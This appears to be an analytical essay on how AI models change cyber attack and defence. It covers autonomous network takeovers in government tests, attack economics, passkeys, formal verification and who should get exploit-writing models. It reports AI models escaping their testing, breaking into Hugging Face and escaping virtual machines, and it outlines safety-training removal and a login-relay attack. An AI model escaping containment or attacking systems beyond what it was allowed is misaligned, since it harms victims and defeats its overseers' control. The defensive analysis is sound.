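ARTEX's users needed only mid-tier models. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested stronger models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had strengthened the network's defences and planted no way in, so the models had to find routes that the designers did not intend. The first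 model to beat one of the institute's earlier tests, in April, had faced a small, weakly defended network.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The job was easier because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. The missing security team seems to me the most important of these conditions, because five hours is a long time to go unnoticed. The result shows that the model can find a way through a well-built network, but a company with people watching might still catch it.

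On this test, Gibler was right when he wrote in September that Astra was "more than just incrementally better than 5.6 Sol", though his job at OpenAI could make the claim look like advertising. In the same month, tl;dr sec summarised a test by the consultancy Booz Allen, in which 18 American and Chinese models attacked a realistic company network. Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra got all the way through, and Booz Allen expected most models to reach that level within six months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

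### Smaller targets

On their Black Hat panel in August, Gibler and Robby Winchester of the security company SpecterOps also discussed how easier attacks change which organisations are worth attacking. A ransomware gang has a fixed number of people and hours, the panel argued, so some organisations have never been worth its time. They become worth it if the effort of looking for a way in drops far enough. CyberWire's transcript attributes this argument to Winchester, but it seems to swap the two men's names in places, so the argument may be Gibler's.

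A criminal breaks even when the money from a successful attack equals the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success. Suppose an attempt takes $5,000 worth of a skilled person's time and works once in 20 tries. Each success then has to bring in $100,000, which rules out most small businesses as targets. At $25 an attempt and the same odds, $500 is enough. Only the $25 comes from a real case, and the calculation omits work that agents may not do as cheaply, such as negotiating a ransom and laundering the money.

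The panel also said that companies that avoided break-ins through luck will now need to be good at security. Winchester cautioned that although getting into a network has become easy, that doesn't make every later step easy.

The known victims don't yet support the prediction about small organisations. ARTEX's users targeted banks, and hackerbot-claw attacked large technology companies. But a break-in at a bank is far more likely to make the news than one at a dentist's office, so there could be many small victims that nobody has counted.

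### Phishing, fake documents and stolen logins

The same economics should apply to fraud, where a criminal can send any number of messages and needs only a few people to believe them. Gibler offers little analysis of this. His February 2024 notes in tl;dr sec mention OnlyFake, an underground website that sold realistic photos of fake identity documents for $15. He thought this could streamline "everything from bank fraud to laundering stolen funds". Much of the rest of the notes concerns sexual images made without consent, including pictures of Taylor Swift and of more than 40 high school girls in New Jersey. These are serious harms, but they have little to do with whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

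A low price for a fake document is also weak evidence of more fraud, because the document still has to get past a bank's checks. A proper test would compare how often people hand over money or passwords in response to AI-written and human-written messages, or count how many fake documents banks accept. Gibler's notes include no such figures. On the Black Hat panel, Winchester said that spelling and grammar mistakes should disappear. Those mistakes used to give many phishing emails away, so people will have to rely on other signs. Winchester offered no measurements either.

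Criminals can also rent what they need without any AI. A paid item in tl;dr sec described NovaCookies, a $320-a-month service for breaking into Microsoft 365 accounts. It places a relay between the victim and Microsoft's real login page. When the victim enters a password and a one-time code, the relay passes both along, and the criminal keeps the resulting session, which proves that the user has already logged in. Gibler commented that criminals' business models are always interesting.

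In the same issue, Gibler said he was "stoked for the day" when almost all logins use passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key stored on the user's device or synced between devices. A passkey works only on the site it was made for, so a phishing victim has nothing to type into a fake page, however convincing the email is. Gibler was commenting on research by Arie Olshtein of Palo Alto Networks, who found three ways to take over accounts protected by Google's synced passkeys. All three require the attacker to have compromised the victim's computer first.

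## Why he thinks defenders can win, and what he advises security staff

Gibler is optimistic mainly because of secure-by-design defences such as passkeys, which defeat phishing emails without requiring people to get better at spotting them. He wrote in tl;dr sec, when announcing his new job, that the security community could meaningfully improve the world's security over the next few years, and stressed that he was serious.

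### Removing whole classes of flaw

Madhavapeddy's fix for the cohttp bug repaired only one library. To get rid of path traversal altogether, a company would write a single function for opening files that can't return anything from outside the shared folder, and make all its programs use it. After that, a developer who has never heard of path traversal can't introduce it by accident.

Someone still has to build the safe component and replace the old code everywhere. On the CyberWire panel at Black Hat, Gibler said that security professionals have deep expertise but "maybe we're not the best developers". Coding models now let them build their own libraries, tools and infrastructure that are secure by default, meaning safe unless a developer deliberately changes them. He added that attackers get the same help and can write custom tools for a single target.

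He has said less about replacing old code, but in September he wrote in tl;dr sec that language models are very good at rebuilding a program from scratch if they have an "oracle", such as a thorough test suite or the original program, to check their work against. One of his examples was Anthropic's port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Gibler wasn't talking about security there, but Rust's compiler rejects most of the memory errors behind many serious exploits, so easy ports to Rust would remove a large class of flaws. Other flaws would remain, because a port that behaves exactly like the original also lacks any permission checks the original lacked.

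Even small changes like this take work. The same issue described how Leif Dreizler of Semgrep protected about 350 code repositories against a known trick. Attackers had taken over a popular component for automated jobs and redirected all its version labels to malicious code. Dreizler made every repository refer to such components by a fingerprint of their exact contents, which nobody can redirect. But some components called others without a fingerprint, and this kept breaking the rollout.

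Casey Ellis, who founded the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, makes this point more generally in *Dichotomies* (2026). He believes AI could rewrite much of today's deployed software within 18 months, but doesn't believe anyone could get the new versions into use that fast. His example, in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (2026), is a Windows XP machine at an airport whose software nobody has updated because it depends on something older than the iPhone.

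OpenAI has a more modest goal. Its president, Greg Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company wants to eliminate some classes of vulnerability in newly written code, and is starting to train models specifically to write secure code. That code will still need review, and the model that wrote it may be a poor choice of reviewer. In a study Gibler summarised in tl;dr sec, the code review company Greptile compared 500 code changes written by Claude Code with 500 written by Codex. Each model caught more of the serious bugs in the other's code than in its own, and a model tends to miss in review the mistakes it makes most often.

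### Cheaper proofs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that code has a stated property. Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers every input within its assumptions. In tl;dr sec's *Perplexity's Bumblebee, Evading Cloud Logging, AI Vuln Hunting Spec* (June 2026), Gibler summarised an essay by Yaron Minsky of Jane Street. Jane Street is building a formal methods team after 25 years of scepticism, because Minsky thinks AI agents have made proofs easier to write and more useful. Agents write a lot of sloppy code that needs strong checking, and a proof checker gives them reliable feedback while they work.

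Gibler suggested asking, after any big change in technology, what used to be too slow or costly and might now make sense. He then said he is "actually pretty bullish on formal methods in the AI era".

Brockman similarly writes that OpenAI's models are very good at mathematical proofs, and that they can verify the security of software in a way that people have found intractable. His essay doesn't give costs or an example of a finished proof.

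But each proof covers only what it states. A proof that a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake. It would not have helped the South Korean banks either. A system with no memory errors can still show a customer's records to a stranger, unless someone has written down who may see what and proved that the code enforces those rules. Even then, a proof about code doesn't stop an attacker who logs in with a leaked password.

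### Who should get the strongest models

All of this helps defenders only if they have capable models. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted people and companies its most capable security models. At Black Hat, Gibler described abilities ranging from finding and fixing vulnerabilities to writing exploits. OpenAI wants as many defenders as possible to be able to find and fix vulnerabilities, and its ordinary models already search code for bugs, read logs and examine malware. Exploit writing helps attackers more, so OpenAI restricts it to those with a legitimate use for it, such as penetration testers. A company scanning its own network could use an ordinary model, which won't attack what it finds, then a specialised one to prove that a flaw is exploitable.

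The division is harder to apply during a real investigation, because defenders have to show a model the attacker's actual commands and malware. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the company's testing and broke into Hugging Face. Willison quotes Hugging Face's complaint that safeguards on the commercial models it first tried blocked its forensic work, while the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Brockman now advises companies to get approval for Trusted Access before they need it and to practise using it on logs and alerts.

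In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Joshua Saxe (2026) objects to restrictions like these. Saxe was the AI security tech lead at Meta and has since co-founded a security company. He argues that open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, and that attackers can remove their safety training and tune them for hacking. Attackers also have good reason to avoid closed models, because the developers watch for abuse. He concludes that the restrictions mainly limit defenders, who outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check software before they release it. Saxe would make the strongest closed models widely available and monitor how people use them.

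In ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, Saxe says defenders have fixed tens of thousands of vulnerabilities with AI's help, while attackers still rely mostly on deceiving people and on known bugs. The US government delayed the release of Mythos and GPT-5.6, and he thinks releasing them faster would have done more good than harm. He also wants governments to make critical institutions, such as healthcare providers, adopt AI defences by set dates. Gibler summarised that proposal in August, in tl;dr sec's *Figma's Agentic Detection, Agent Identity, Uber's Agent-(E)DR*, but did not comment on it.

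Saxe's premise about open-weight models has held up well. Jaeho Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM 5.3 used Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In Anthropic's March test, Claude had rarely managed to exploit Firefox.

The best reply to Saxe is that even a few months' head start is useful. Booz Allen expected most models to catch up with the leaders within six months. If a typical company takes 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers are using, six months is enough for two rounds of patching before everyone has a model that writes exploits equally well. Trusted Access also leaves most bug finding and fixing, the work behind Saxe's tens of thousands of repairs, open to everybody.

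Removing a model's safety training can also damage the model. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, calls removal "trivial" in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). But when John McIntosh tested models altered this way on a known FreeBSD bug, the most heavily altered one accepted 96% of candidate bugs as real, compared with 65% for the original. The altered model produced 138 false positives and never found the actual bug. The alteration seems to have removed its ability to reject bad findings along with its ability to refuse requests. McIntosh tested small models and one method of removal, so a well-funded attacker could probably do better.

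That reply justifies vetting people before AI helps them write exploits, but it does little to solve the problem for Madhavapeddy, whom Claude Fable refused to help. A vetting scheme has to approve people like him quickly, or large companies whose software was already in better shape will get the head start.

Saxe's other evidence has held up less well. In July he wrote that "the sky is not falling". By the end of October, Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described that month's serious disclosures as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Saxe had also changed his emphasis by then. In the August post, he expected substantial damage in 2027 and beyond, but he still thought the remedy was faster adoption by defenders.

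### Two or three years of hardening in a month

Gibler's advice in August was to hurry. He wrote that he knew a few companies trying to do two to three years of security hardening in the next month, and added, "I don't think they're wrong." He was commenting on the essay in which Brockman argues that defenders have limited time to act before attackers get open-weight models as capable as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

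Brockman tried the idea on his personal website. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 15 minutes to find 13 issues, many of which probably weren't exploitable on their own, and fixed them over the next hour. It changed the site's security settings, removed an insecure library and moved the site to another host. Brockman recommends that companies give their security team an agent immediately, starting with systems that face the internet. The agent would sort through the backlog of findings, draft fixes and test them. He says people should still review the important changes, and he warns against trying to build a fully autonomous security operation at the start.

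His website was an easy case because he was the only person who had to approve anything. Ellis points out that an attacker using a model doesn't need approval from a change advisory board or a budget for the next fiscal year. A company trying to do three years of work in a month has to speed up its approvals as well as its engineering. Miessler added this obstacle to his forecast in September.

Brockman, whose company sells such agents, says that competitors' tools will also work. He admits that OpenAI underestimated its models' cyber abilities, and The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* adds that in July the company had disbanded the team that assessed this risk.

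In August, Brockman wrote that the window "is open now". In September, OpenAI published *The defender's window is closing*, on the "Defense Factory", an automated system that continuously finds, validates and fixes vulnerabilities. Gibler gave part of the keynote at OpenAI's security summit that month. The company planned to announce wider access for critical infrastructure organisations there, but Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026) noted that many of them struggle to pay for and hire security teams.

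The tools needn't cost much. Gibler praised a post by Pablo Vidal of Grow Therapy, whose system runs 20 searches a day for signs of intruders across 15 sources of logs, for under $500 a month. A cheaper model gathers the data, then a stronger one compares it with normal activity and generates arguments against its own findings. Before Vidal added that last step, about 40% of the findings were noise. At the design company Figma, a larger system that investigates alerts and proposes fixes cut the time to resolve complex alerts by roughly 70%. Both companies had engineers who could build these systems, but a small water utility may not.

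### What to do first

Most of Gibler's practical advice is old. At Black Hat he said the core practices haven't changed much and are "maybe more true now". Ellis also expects the same fundamentals, carried out faster.

Gibler wants companies to patch quickly, because they can no longer assume that a few months' delay is safe or that nobody will bother to attack them. To do that, a company has to find out quickly whether an update will break its systems, so good automated tests are part of its security.

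He also advises limiting what any single person or account can do. An agent on an employee's laptop may be able to use that employee's passwords and open sessions, so the same limits protect against a careless agent, a dishonest employee and a thief with a stolen login. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives similar advice based on the Hugging Face break-in, recommending minimal permissions, credentials that expire quickly, and monitoring of machine accounts. For coding agents, Gibler suggests a mode in which a second model checks each action, instead of letting the agent do anything without asking.

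He also recommends multi-factor login, which requires something besides a password. Passkeys are safer than one-time codes, which a relay like NovaCookies can get past.

His most distinctive suggestion is to test continuously that protections work. Companies sometimes wrongly assume, for example, that one part of their network can never reach a certain database. OpenAI's internal attack team has placed agents at different points in the company's systems and told them to get around the controls. Prevention matters more when attackers are fast. Gibler mentioned a test in which an agent moved through a cloud environment, and noted that cloud logs may arrive only every five minutes or so. An agent could do real harm before defenders see the first log entry.

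Finally, he endorsed two recommendations that Dinaburg made after GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from virtual machines. One is to build on hardened, stripped-down components such as Firecracker, the only virtual machine in the test that the model failed to escape. The other is to prefer software that gets rapid updates. This second recommendation is hard to combine with Dreizler's work at Semgrep, because a component fixed to one exact version isn't repaired until somebody moves it to a newer one. Companies need both protections, and a quick way to approve new versions.

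Gibler featured another short list, "3 security priorities in a world with powerful AI", in issue #353 in November. The priorities are Miessler's, from *The Post-AI Security Floor* (2026):

1. List everything you have put online, even if only in a text file, because attackers look for the old server you forgot to turn off.
2. Take as much of it as possible off the open internet, using services such as Tailscale that answer only devices you have approved.
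3. Rely less on small security vendors that hold many customers' credentials, since they are attractive targets without the money to defend themselves.

The first two take little effort and are hard to argue with. The third has a drawback, because large platforms can fail on a larger scale. In August, Gibler summarised research by the security company Wiz, which found that a single query could have compromised every database in Microsoft's Azure Cosmos DB service. Microsoft released a first fix within 48 hours and later redesigned the service to eliminate the master key that made the attack possible. Few small vendors could respond that well, though most of them also have access to much less data.

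### Careers in security

Gibler says AI lets security specialists who couldn't build much software before do so now. In March, he recommended a talk by Dan Guido in tl;dr sec as probably the best resource he had seen on making a company "AI-native". Guido described how Trail of Bits had changed its working habits with shared instructions for agents, standard settings, isolated environments and hackathons. Gibler especially liked that Guido discussed how to support people who fear being replaced or wonder who they are if AI does parts of their job better.

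In a talk featured in the same issue, Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, said he expects companies to employ fewer and more senior security staff, each supervising AI agents, and to assemble their defences from specialised parts that vendors supply. Gibler called the talk great and highlighted a slide on how AI had already affected security teams, but he didn't say whether he agreed about team size.

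Stamos also predicted that within six to nine months every company would have to worry about zero-days, whereas only about 25 of the Fortune 500 once did. That period ends this month. Zero-days have become easier to find, but the attackers who used ARTEX got into banks without using any.

If he is right about senior staff, companies will have to find another way to train them. Sorting alerts is a common first job in security, but Brockman says AI now does almost all of the initial sorting at OpenAI. Newcomers could instead learn by building the kind of tools Gibler discusses, if someone hires them to do it.
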